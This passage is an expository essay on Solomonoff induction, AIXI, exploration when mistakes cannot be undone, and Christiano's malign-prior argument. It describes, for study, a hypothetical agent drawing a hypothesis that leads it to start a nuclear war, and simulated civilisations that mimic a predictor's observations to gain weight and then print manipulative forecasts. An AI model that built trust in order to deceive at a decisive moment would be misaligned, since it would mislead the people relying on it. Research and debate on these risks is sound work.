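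This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging. If the true process is zeros forever, each rival is ruled out when its date passes, and the combined weight of the remaining rivals tends to zero because the weights have a finite sum. If the truth is 1,000,003 zeros followed by 1s, M's beliefs about the distant future are badly wrong for the first million steps and converge only after the change. The two records are identical at step one million, so a forecaster cannot tell at that point whether its beliefs have converged.

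When the 1 arrives, M loses about K(n) bits at once. It then recovers within a few steps, because the date of the change is now part of the record and M only has to learn what follows it. The recovery helps only if there are still forecasts to make.

A process that always prints a million zeros and then 1s cannot be stationary. In a stationary process, the probability of a string doesn't depend on its position, so a run is no more likely to open with n zeros and a 1 than with n−1 zeros and a 1, since the longer opening ends with the shorter one. The openings with 0, 1, 2, …, n zeros before the first 1 are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. The last of these n+1 openings is the least likely, so its probability is at most 1/(n+1). Any stationary process therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of opening with exactly a million zeros followed by a 1, while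 this process is certain to do so. Unlike the bound in Solomonoff's theorem, this one applies to a particular step, and it does not require ergodicity.

### Does Solomonoff induction assume approximate ergodicity?

The theorem for Solomonoff induction does not assume that the world is even roughly ergodic, although the predictor learns from a single trajectory. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives computability as the only assumption about the true distribution. The two-coin process, for example, is not ergodic, but the theorem still applies to it.

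Leike's thesis comes close to the claim, but it concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. The thesis drops several assumptions that are usual in that field, including ergodicity, and keeps only computability. However, Leike describes ergodicity as the assumption that "the agent can recover from any mistakes", which is related to the property that Birkhoff's theorem requires but different from it. If a system has finitely many states and can always get from any one of them to any other, a long run visits all of them repeatedly, so the run is representative and the agent can recover from any mistake. But mistakes can also be recoverable in a process that is not ergodic in the statistical sense, such as the two-coin process, where a forecaster who bets on the wrong coin early on loses very little.

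The claim is easier to defend when it is about how people use the theorem. Someone may note that M has been wrong once in a thousand steps and expect the same of the next thousand, which treats past errors as a sample of future ones. That inference is sound for independent trials, where a million trials without a failure would support a failure rate of at most about three in a million at the usual 95% confidence level. Solomonoff's theorem does not support any such figure, as the example of the million zeros showed.

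Ergodicity alone does not justify reading a past success rate as a future one. Birkhoff's theorem guarantees that frequencies eventually settle, but it does not limit how long this takes. The occasionally redrawn coin is ergodic, yet it shows a steady frequency of 0.9 or 0.1 for about a billion tosses before the frequency changes. Statisticians who want stronger guarantees usually add mixing conditions, which limit how strongly the present depends on the distant past. Györfi and colleagues called such conditions plausible but difficult to check, and in 1998 they knew of virtually no work on inferring them from data.

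Ergodicity matters most directly for conclusions about runs or situations that the predictor has not encountered. In an ergodic process, every block of symbols with positive probability eventually appears, with a frequency that matches its probability, so a long enough record covers everything that could have happened. Without ergodicity, a forecaster with a million tosses of the 0.9 coin has no evidence about what a fresh draw of the coin would give. M still assigns probabilities in such cases, but they come from its prior weights.

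It would be hard to tell from a record that this assumption is wrong. Ryabko and Ryabko show that for any sequence, however irregular, some stationary ergodic process predicts it well. Their process uses a counter that climbs from j to j+1 with probability j²/(j+1)² and otherwise falls back to 1. When the counter is at j, the process outputs the jth symbol of the given sequence. The probability that the counter starts at 1 and climbs for a million steps without falling back is inversely proportional to only the square of the length, so the process's total log loss on the first million symbols is at most about 41 bits. The construction works even for a sequence of a million 0s followed by 1s. Ryabko and Ryabko use it to prove that no single predictor can succeed on every process for which some stationary ergodic predictor does, since that class contains every individual sequence.

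In the remaining use of the theorem, a few bad forecasts seem not to matter, because a finite total loss averages out to zero per step over an endless sequence. Whether this is right depends on the consequences of an error. Suppose someone bets at even odds and at each step divides all their money between 0 and 1 in proportion to M's probabilities. If M gave the true bit a probability of 2^(−20), their money falls to about a 500,000th of what it was. Once M is again nearly certain and correct, their money doubles at almost every step, which recovers the loss in about 20 steps. Over the whole sequence, this bettor never has less than 2^(−K(μ)) times the money of someone who divides it according to μ. Log loss is the right measure for such a bettor. A bettor who instead stakes everything on whichever bit M gives the higher probability does slightly better for a million steps, then loses everything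 and has nothing left to bet on M's later good forecasts.

For this purpose the world has to be ergodic, by which Leike means that an agent can recover from its mistakes. He observes that a program learning to play Atari games always gets another game after losing, so it has little need to be careful. But a robot that drives off a cliff may not be able to learn from it, and Leike concludes that agents must avoid some mistakes without any training examples. Hutter similarly distinguishes passive problems, where actions don't affect the environment, from active ones, where they do. Taking an umbrella does not change the weather, but the wrong treatment may kill a patient. Solomonoff's theorem covers the passive case, where the sequence continues regardless of the predictions. Daniil Ryabko adds that an environment's responses to an exploring agent are bound to be non-stationary, so methods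 developed for stationary data do not directly apply to agents that act.

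## Learning by acting when mistakes cannot be undone

When an agent can act, its actions partly determine what it observes. The standard mathematical model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI predicts with a version of the Solomonoff prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward under that prior.

### AIXI and what it can learn

At each step t, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept, given the whole history and the latest action. AIXI mixes environments by description length, just as M mixes hypotheses about sequences:

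ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(percepts | actions).

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value V at step t is the average reward it can expect from then on, with a weight γ_k for the reward r_k at step k:

V = E[γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + …] / (γ_t + γ_(t+1) + …).

The weights have a finite sum, so rewards in the far future count for little. Values range from 0 (no reward ever again) to 1 (the maximum reward forever). AIXI is the policy with the highest value under ξ, and like M it is uncomputable.

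Solomonoff's guarantee carries over to AIXI only in part. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Suppose an agent has played one slot machine a million times and never played the one beside it. Its predictions about the first machine may be almost perfect while its beliefs about the second are badly wrong. The wrong beliefs add nothing to its log loss, but they could make it miss a lot of reward.

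The obvious remedy is to try the second machine. Reinforcement learning researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means taking the action that already looks best. An agent that tries a slot machine loses at most one step's reward, because it can go straight back to the other one.

### Two doors

Now suppose the agent must open one of two doors at the first step. In environment X, the left door gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the right door gives 0, whatever the agent does later. In environment Y, the rewards are swapped. The wrong door leads to a trap, a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes.

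Let p be the probability that a policy opens the left door. The agent has observed nothing yet, so p is the same in X and Y. The policy's value is p in X and 1 − p in Y, whereas the best policy for each environment has value 1. The two shortfalls, 1 − p and p, sum to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin loses half the achievable reward in both environments. Always opening the left door loses nothing in X and everything in Y. More computing power or a longer life wouldn't help, because the agent gets useful evidence only after it opens a door, and no later choice affects its reward.

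The same problem is very easy for a predictor. Someone who gives X and Y equal weight and watches another person open a door loses one bit on the first reward and predicts perfectly after that.

The usual measure of an agent's failure is regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the environment. In the two-door example, regret in one of the environments grows by at least half a unit of reward per step, forever. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) note in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that traps make worst-case regret grow this way in general classes of environments.

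Regret also depends on what counts as the environment. Suppose there is only one environment, in which a fair coin decides which door is good after the agent has chosen. Even someone who knows this environment perfectly can expect only half the maximum reward, so the agent has no regret. Yet it has the same prospects as an agent with equal credence in X and Y. The same issue arose for prediction in the example of the coin drawn once.

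### When an agent can learn to act well

Some classes of environments do allow learning. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class if its average reward converges to the best achievable average in every environment of the class. A Bayes-optimal policy is one with the highest value under a mixture of the class. Hutter proves that if a countable class has a self-optimising policy, the Bayes-optimal policy is also self-optimising for any mixture that gives every environment positive weight.

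The proof resembles the one for prediction. Let D(ν) be the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in environment ν, and Δ(ν) the shortfall of some rival policy. If μ is the true environment, then

w(μ) D(μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) D(ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) Δ(ν).

The first inequality holds because no shortfall is negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average value, and therefore the lowest weighted average shortfall. If the rival's shortfall is at most Δ in every environment, it follows that

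D(μ) ≤ Δ / w(μ).

The weight matters far more here than it does in prediction. If the true environment has a description of 30 bits, a predictor's extra log loss is at most 30 bits, but the bound on an agent's shortfall is the rival's shortfall multiplied by 2^30, or about a billion. The bound is still useful when the rival's average shortfall tends to zero, since a billion times that shortfall also tends to zero. It is useless in the two-door problem, where the best rival loses one half in both environments and each environment has weight one half, so the bound is 1, the most that any agent could lose.

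The class of all computable environments contains both X and Y, so it has no self-optimising policy and Hutter's theorem does not apply to AIXI.

It does apply to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. His example of a self-optimising policy for a life of m steps acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. In a life of a million steps, it would explore for 10,000 steps, losing at most 1% of the reward. Errors in the estimates reduce the reward by about another 1%, multiplied by a constant that depends on the environment and can be enormous. With 31 states and two actions, the proof guarantees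 a probability of only about one in a billion that 30 random actions will reach a given state, even if every action has a fixed result.

For an agent that discounts the future, Hutter also requires the effective horizon to grow without limit as the agent ages. The effective horizon is the number of steps ahead that carry most of the weight in the agent's value. Weights of 1/k² satisfy this condition, because at step k about half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2k. Geometric weights, such as 0.99^k, are more common but fail it, because an agent that uses them looks the same distance ahead at every age. A long period of exploration therefore never becomes a small part of the future the agent cares about.

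Leike cites a more exact result for ergodic Markov decision processes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret after t steps is at most of order d·S·√(A·t), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the average number of steps a policy needs to get from one state to any other. Quadrupling the time therefore only doubles the bound. If the process contains a state the agent can't leave, d is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

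### From eventual optimality to low regret

Another approach keeps the large class of environments but sets a weaker goal, asymptotic optimality. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its value converges to the highest value still achievable from the agent's current position. Leike and colleagues prove a version of this for Thompson sampling, an old method in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In any countable class that includes the true environment, with or without traps, the probability that the agent falls short of the highest achievable value by any given margin tends to zero.

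This guarantee is weak because it only concerns what is "still achievable." An agent that has opened the wrong door can achieve nothing more, so every action from the second step onward counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps.

Their remedy is an extra assumption about the environment, which they call recoverability. It compares two agents. One follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best policy, while the other follows the best policy all along. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the two agents' values from step t onward tends to zero as t grows. In the two-door problem the difference is 1 at every step after the first.

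Recoverability and asymptotic optimality together imply low regret. Asymptotic optimality means that the agent eventually does nearly as well as anyone could from its current position. Recoverability means that this position is nearly as good as the one it would have reached by acting perfectly from the start. If the weights on future rewards are positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t, regret per step tends to zero. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate is probably impossible for such large classes of environments.

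Whether an environment counts as recoverable also depends on the choice of weights. If a mistake takes 100 steps to repair, an agent that looks 1000 steps ahead loses at most 10% of the value, and one that looks a million steps ahead loses at most 0.01%. With geometric weights the percentage never falls, so a recoverable environment would have to allow faster and faster repairs as time goes on. Some environments therefore don't count as recoverable under geometric weights, even though an agent can always get back to where it was.

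### A threat that the agent never tests

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and Leike and Hutter show how badly it can do with an unlucky prior. Take any computable policy π, such as "do nothing". Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Then build a new mixture,

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ,

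where ε is a small positive number. This mixture still gives positive weight to every environment that ξ does, so it is just as universal. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior.

ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that it will lose all future reward if it deviates. The value of deviating is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, even if ξ alone would predict the maximum reward for it. As long as ξ gives π a value above 0.01, the agent keeps following π and never gets evidence against its belief about deviating.

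Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. The reward after each guess reveals the correct bit, so AIXI can still learn the sequence. It may be able to predict the next bit and still give the wrong answer, because its prior makes punishment likely if it departs from π.

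As a predictor, the dogmatic mixture is nearly as good as the original. On any history in which the agent follows π, ξ′ gives the percepts slightly more than half the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss is less than one bit higher. But the same change can deprive an agent of nearly all its reward, so AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. AIXI also has the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's value over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. But the weights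 depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, and with a suitable choice, a policy that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

A defender of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose the dogmatic machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but it is hard to rule out. Requiring that it and a reference machine each have a short interpreter on the other does not exclude it, because both interpreters are short when π and ε are simple and ε is not extremely small. A more natural prior would presumably also contain hypotheses under which deviating from π brings permanent reward, and these might roughly cancel the threats, but the definition of AIXI does not guarantee this.

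The problem disappears in two special cases. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, later punishment can't deter it, and it succeeds at sequence prediction. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if its hypotheses are all ergodic Markov decision processes and its horizon grows without limit. This works because none of its hypotheses includes a permanent punishment, which means the agent is certain from the outset that traps do not exist.

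### What thorough exploration costs

A Bayesian agent can stop exploring even when its prior is not contrived. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of ½. The risky action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. There is a 25% chance that it gives 1 from the start, and later dates are progressively less likely. The agent weights each reward 90% as much as the one before.

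At the first step, trying the risky action once and then choosing accordingly is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. But if the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever yield a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the true date is step 200, the agent gets half the reward it could have had for the rest of its life.

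Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour. But an asymptotically optimal agent can't give up in this way, because it has to succeed in every computable environment, including the one where the date is step 200. Their central lemma shows how much exploration this requires. It assumes that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1, so there is always a higher value the agent could look for. Under that assumption, for any computable plan of action and any recurring type of situation that a program can recognise, the agent carries out the plan in that situation infinitely often.

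To see why, suppose the agent carries out some one-step plan five times and never again, although suitable situations keep arising. Some other computable environment behaves like the true one until the sixth attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be identical in both environments, so it would never make the sixth attempt in the second one either. It would be one step away from permanent maximum reward and never take that step, so its value would keep falling short of the best achievable and it would not be asymptotically optimal. The result extends to longer plans by induction.

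If an agent repeatedly tries a plan that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it each time, its probability of surviving 10,000 attempts is less than one in 20,000. If it keeps trying forever, its probability of survival is zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some plan of fixed length would have at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent.

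They call an agent in the second condition incapacitated, reasoning that a person or an autopilot that could not possibly destroy itself would have lost most of its ordinary abilities. They accept that the term doesn't fit a chess program. An agent could conceivably also reach this condition by making its surroundings safe. But even a deliberate attempt at self-destruction would then have to fail almost every time, which would be strange for an agent with much power over the physical world.

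The theorem gives no timescale for destruction, and an agent that explores less and less often might last for a very long time. But the theorem undermines asymptotic optimality as a goal. In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed the strong form, in which the shortfall tends to zero with probability 1, as impossible, but the proof they cited covered only policies that never randomise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) described a randomising agent, Inq, that achieves the strong form with a bounded horizon. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. No reinforcement learning agent at the time had a stronger optimality guarantee, yet according to Cohen and colleagues, Inq's way of exploring gets it destroyed or incapacitated.

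One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, so he never settled the question, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to keep jumping to test it.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming ergodicity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the common assumption that measurement noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes a bell curve often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, but one that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in a world with traps, because it ignores the possibility of permanent failure. They propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor instead.

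### How humans have avoided traps

Humans have learned a great deal in a world that contains traps, without the whole species falling into one. Researchers who study learning in such worlds disagree about why, and so about what a theory of intelligent agents should assume.

One explanation is that the environment has been favourable. For most of history, no individual or small group could have ruined things for everyone, and large numbers of people rarely tried the same untested idea at once. When someone made a fatal mistake, others learned from it. On this view, each human life is like one game in a series. Evolution fits the same pattern, since billions of years of random variation never produced an organism that destroyed all life.

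The rival explanation is that people avoid traps by reasoning. People did not need to fight several nuclear wars to learn whether deterrence works. Governments restricted chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, using scientific knowledge that no one could have gained by trial and error in a single lifetime. Supporters add that most species have died out, so the environment can't be very favourable. They think reasoning works because the world's structure lets knowledge carry over to new cases. Physical laws are the same everywhere, most effects of an action stay local and fade, and small systems often behave like large ones.

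The ozone example is weaker than it looks, because governments acted only after some damage was visible. Nuclear deterrence is a better example of people avoiding something they had never tried.

Supporters of the first explanation accept that people reason, but they use "learning" to mean any method that starts out ignorant of its environment, including one that reasons. They want to know what must be true of the world for any such method to succeed. One suggestion is that the world comes in layers, each fairly safe to explore for someone who has studied the earlier ones. Through slow trial and error, evolution gave humans useful instincts, and human societies then learned enough to recognise the danger of nuclear war before they could wage one.

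Critics doubt that the present world is like this and object to running an agent that relies on it. Suppose an agent that uses Thompson sampling assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial, perhaps because it would stop other dangerous technologies for a long time. Each time the agent draws a hypothesis, it has a 5% chance of drawing that one and starting a war. The critics would give up asymptotic optimality and have the agent maximise expected reward under a good prior. Faced with the two doors, it would keep both hypotheses and open the door that seemed more likely to be right.

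The drawback of this approach is that the agent does well only on average over its prior, with no guarantee for the world it is in. A Bayesian agent that gives enough weight to the idea that raising its left arm leads to disaster will never raise it, for the same reason that AIXI follows a dogmatic prior. If intelligence works in this world, something should explain why the prior suits this world. The critics answer that evolution selected the prior, and the other side largely agrees that evolution gave humans a rough summary of how physics behaves. The two sides still disagree about whether a theory should guarantee success in a whole class of worlds or only on average.

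Neither side has a precise condition that describes the real world. One proposed explanation for why the world is learnable is that people always learn enough to avoid a trap before they reach it, but this is hard to distinguish from simply assuming that the world is learnable. The historical record is also weaker evidence for favourable surroundings than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a mistake that destroyed the world. Early experimenters with electricity, for example, did not know enough physics to be sure that their experiments were safe for everyone.

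## How agents inside a program could steer predictions

The malign-prior argument comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2016, he argued that anyone who based an important decision on M would probably be relying on programs that contain civilisations, and that some of those civilisations would choose their output to influence the decision.

An early follow-up, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, describes how people might come to depend on M in this way. They feed M a sequence of bits from a sensor. The next bits will come from a person who is about to spend a year thinking in a sealed room. M can forecast those bits today, so its users can act on that person's conclusions without waiting a year. Every program that has matched the sensor's bits so far contributes to the forecast.

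Most of the debate about Christiano's argument has taken place in internet forum posts and comments. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten such posts from 2018 to 2025. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) is one of the fullest explanations of the argument. Christiano later called his original post unclear and retold the argument as a story in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critique by Michael Cohen. Cohen is also one of the three researchers who proved the theorem about exploring agents that get destroyed.

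### The argument step by step

The argument has six premises:

1. Some very short programs compute large universes with simple laws.
2. In some of these universes, consequentialists evolve and eventually control much of their surroundings.
3. They discover how simple their laws are, infer that someone may be running their universe as a hypothesis, and work out which events in it a short program would be likely to print.
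4. Some of them want to affect other universes, and they can work out where someone uses a Solomonoff prior for an important decision and what that person has observed.
5. They make the printed events match those observations, so their program keeps its weight while programs that predict badly lose theirs.
6. When the important decision comes, they print something else, which they choose for its effect on the person who relies on it.

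If all six conditions hold for some program, that program is a malign hypothesis, and M's forecast at the moment of decision depends partly on what the program's inhabitants want. The conditions don't determine how strong this influence is, because the true hypothesis also has weight.

In Christiano's story, a civilisation has spread through its universe and finds that its entire physics amounts to a Turing machine with 22 states. Its members see Turing machines as a curiosity, with no special claim to be the basis of reality. But they have simulated vast numbers of other civilisations and know that perhaps one in a million defines a universal prior with something equivalent to Turing machines. Their physics is therefore a clue that they may exist inside someone's calculation, though other simple structures could produce the same physics. They decide to devote a tiny fraction of their resources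 to the possibility.

Xu stresses that the argument is closer to a claim that one such universe exists than to a claim about most of them. Most civilisations may have no interest in other people's predictions, but one simple universe is enough if it contains consequentialists who care about the decision in question. "Simple" here only means simple compared with other programs that predict the data equally well.

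Christiano measures doubts about the premises in bits. If only one civilisation in a thousand would try to influence M, then picking out a start state that leads to one takes about 10 more bits. If a civilisation decides at random whether to try, with a 1% chance of trying, the penalty is about 7 bits. These penalties are small compared with the length of any program that locates a particular sensor on Earth. But they add up over several doubtful steps, and a malign hypothesis 30 bits longer than the true one starts with only about a billionth of the true one's weight.

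### Why the shortest program may take a detour

The shortest program that predicts one universe could work by simulating another. Xu illustrates the idea with an invented programming language, python^10, which works like Python except that every letter or digit outside quoted text has to appear ten times in a row. The language deletes any that don't. A direct program to print "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters, 50 of them for the word "print".

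Python also has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. Writing exec in python^10 takes 40 characters, but everything inside the quotation marks has its normal length, so the "Hello, world!" program takes 66 characters. A program with a thousand letters and digits takes 10,000 characters directly and about 1,044 through exec. Nearly every shortest program in python^10 is therefore an ordinary Python program wrapped in exec. If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacks, its shortest programs would run without it.

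Xu then considers programs that predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning. The program that simulates the universe may well be the shortest, since the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now, although specifying where the typing takes place then requires more bits. The extra running time isn't penalized, and a larger number of steps can even take fewer bits to specify. For example, 2^1000 repetitions of a step take fewer bits to specify than 7,382,915.

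A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and print what they report. If that universe has simpler laws than ours, this program could be the shortest of all, and the inhabitants would serve as exec.

The analogy is imperfect because the exec command runs whatever text it receives, whereas the inhabitants of another universe can decide what to report, and this difference matters for the argument. The analogy also shows only that an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one, not that this holds for programs that simulate other universes. In python^10, the two lengths can be compared by counting characters, but nobody knows how to make that comparison for universes.

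### Guessing the size of a universe

Xu attempted a rough estimate for one kind of universe, John Conway's Game of Life. It is a grid of cells that live or die at each tick depending on how many of their eight neighbours are alive. Its rules fit in a sentence or two, yet people have built working computers inside it.

Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the lowest figure because consequentialists can concentrate on users whose universal machine gives their universe a short description. He allows 8 bytes (64 bits) for the start state, which is enough for an 8-by-8 block of cells. He notes that a pattern of only 10 live cells can grow forever, and that a 12-cell pattern can copy itself in a variant called HighLife. A rule such as "read this cell every so many ticks" takes perhaps another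 2 bytes.

The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, which gives a prior weight of about 3 × 10^−39. Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the weights at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 2^7920.

Xu makes clear that these figures are guesses. Nobody has shown that an 8-by-8 start state can lead to intelligent life in the Game of Life, and most small patterns soon settle into fixed or repeating shapes. The 6-byte program also assumes a language whose commands suit the task, so the estimate applies only to users with a similarly convenient universal machine.

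Xu compares the 16 bytes with the observations that a user would feed to M before an important decision. Those observations show that someone is using a Solomonoff prior, that the decision is important, and which universal machine defines the prior. He guesses that this information amounts to at least a megabyte. Any program consistent with the data would then be at least a million bytes long. Specifying a universe with consequentialists takes at most a thousand of those bytes, and the rest could specify a universe whose inhabitants care about this particular decision.

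This comparison is weaker than it looks, and Xu admits that it is somewhat circular. A short program can print a long record, so a megabyte of observations doesn't imply a megabyte of program. If the observations do need a million bytes of description, the true hypothesis needs those bytes too. The weights depend on the difference in length between the two programs, and we can infer little about that difference from the size of the data.

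A reviewer of Xu's post complained that nobody on either side had tried to count how many programs below a given length contain universes of consequentialists, and how many contain people who make decisions with a Solomonoff prior. If the people using the prior far outnumber the civilisations that want to influence them, most may never attract any civilisation's attention. The reviewer wanted at least some attempt at numbers, or an explanation of what goes wrong when someone tries to produce them.

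### Finding an output channel

A program that simulates a universe also has to turn it into a sequence of bits. It does this with a bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies which data in a modelled universe are the predictor's observations. The events that the rule reads are called the output channel. In the Game of Life, the channel might be the state of one cell at every thousandth tick, whether some pattern appears in a region, or whether the total number of live cells is odd.

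People on Earth could control some output channels too. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. Anyone who could move the iron would control the program's output. This output rule is long and arbitrary, so the program has very little weight, and consequentialists would look for rules with short descriptions. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell that was alive at the start is easier to specify than most others, and printing its state is simpler than printing the opposite.

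One objection is that a program's inhabitants cannot influence the simplest channels. A program that reads a cell from the first tick will have printed an enormous number of bits before any life evolves. In our universe, most places are too far away for anyone on Earth to affect. Christiano answers that the simplest channels are equally useless to the true hypothesis, which also has to start reading at a particular time and place. A malign hypothesis therefore needs a channel that is simple only relative to the rules of other programs that predict just as well. A late start can also add little to the program's length, because a number such as 10^100 has a short description, and the inhabitants can prepare for times that are easy to describe.

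Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) still treats the late appearance of intelligent life as an obstacle. If such life takes very long to appear, specifying when its simulations become available may take many bits. A program might avoid this by printing nothing until a particular signal appears at a particular place, which would give the inhabitants as long as they liked to prepare, but describing the signal would make the program longer.

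Other channels may be too fast to control in real time. If a program prints the state of a cell at every tick, the inhabitants of the Game of Life could not simulate the Earth fast enough to work out each bit before the next tick. Xu replies that they could calculate the whole message before broadcasting it. It may still be physically impossible to set a cell to any desired value at every tick, just as the speed of light limits what people can do in our universe. The inhabitants would then use the simplest channel they can control, such as one the program reads less often.

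Cohen argues that the inhabitants face a more basic difficulty because they can't see what their program prints. A Turing machine of the relevant kind computes on its work tapes and writes its results on a separate output tape that it never reads. Nothing on the output tape affects the inhabitants, so they can't learn its contents by experiment. Cohen considers a machine with 10 states that reads three binary symbols at a time. It can be in 80 situations, and in each it may print a 0, a 1 or nothing. That gives 3^80 possible output rules, or about 10^38. Even inhabitants who know their physics perfectly have no reason to prefer one of these rules to another, and a random guess at the whole rule carries a penalty of about 127 bits.

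Cohen also doubts that sensible agents would act on such a guess. Someone choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 doesn't toss a coin and then act as if the toss had revealed the answer. He thinks Christiano's account repeatedly replaces reasonable behaviour with a random choice, using up a few bits each time, until the agents' goals explain very little of what they do.

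Christiano replies that the true hypothesis also needs a complicated output rule. None of the 3^80 rules prints what a camera on Earth records. The data on a hard drive are an irregular pattern on a moving planet, and a program needs many extra instructions to find and read them. So the rules to compare are longer ones, some of which read that camera and some of which read signals that a civilisation can arrange.

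A civilisation could write its message in the positions of star-sized clumps of matter, in the most energetic events in its universe, or in a quadrillion identical cameras. It could use many of these channels at once and ignore the ones it can't control, though it would never learn whether any of them worked. The camera on Earth exists earlier, in a universe where less is going on, but Christiano considers this advantage minor. He challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading a camera that is simpler than every rule for reading something a civilisation controls.

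Cohen is right that the inhabitants can't discover their output rule. But this doesn't defeat the argument if the rules that read channels they can control have more total weight than the rules that read one camera. That seems plausible, because a civilisation can design its signals to be easy to find, and nobody designed the camera to be. However, Christiano supports his confidence with examples, and neither he nor Cohen calculated how much weight either kind of rule would have.

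### Costs, motives and rivals

Running time has no effect on a program's weight in M, but it matters to the program's inhabitants, because computers that simulate other universes could be doing something else they value. Xu replies that the amount of computation needed is largely fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is large. Some civilisations will also have far more computing power than others and may find it easy to simulate simpler universes. More computation is needed if a user's decision depends on fine details of history, because a rough simulation would then get the observations wrong and the program would lose its weight.

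Ideally, Christiano's civilisation would sample other civilisations at random, find the data they feed to their predictors, and give more attention to the decisions it cares about. He expects that exact simulation would usually be impossible and that the work would become a research project lasting billions of years. A rough understanding may be enough to identify the kind of decision that matters, but not to match a long record bit by bit. Every bit the inhabitants can't predict reduces the weight of their hypothesis, as it would for an ordinary forecaster.

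The inhabitants also need a reason to steer predictions. Wyeth suspects that wanting to influence distant mathematical universes may be a philosophical mistake. If so, advanced civilisations might not try. He also lists simple physics, early evolution of intelligent life and a great deal of accessible computing power as requirements. He previously rejected Christiano's argument and now sees no obvious logical error in it, but he still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

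If many civilisations try to influence the same decision, some may push a forecast up while others push it down, so their efforts might cancel out. Foreseeing this, they might not bother to try. Xu gives two reasons to doubt that their efforts would cancel. First, a universe whose description is 10 bits shorter than its nearest rival's has about a thousand times the weight, so one civilisation may dominate. Second, civilisations with different values will care about different decisions, so few of the influential ones may be competing over any particular forecast.

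Even civilisations with equal weight could avoid wasting their efforts. If 100 of them want to influence a decision, each could try with a probability of 1%. Each would then get a hundredth of the prize on average, which may be worthwhile if the prize is large. They might also strike a bargain, but because they can't communicate, it would have to be an acausal trade, in which each party predicts what the others would agree to. Wyeth considers such coordination difficult, because civilisations in computable universes can't consult M and may be unable to reason about one another accurately.

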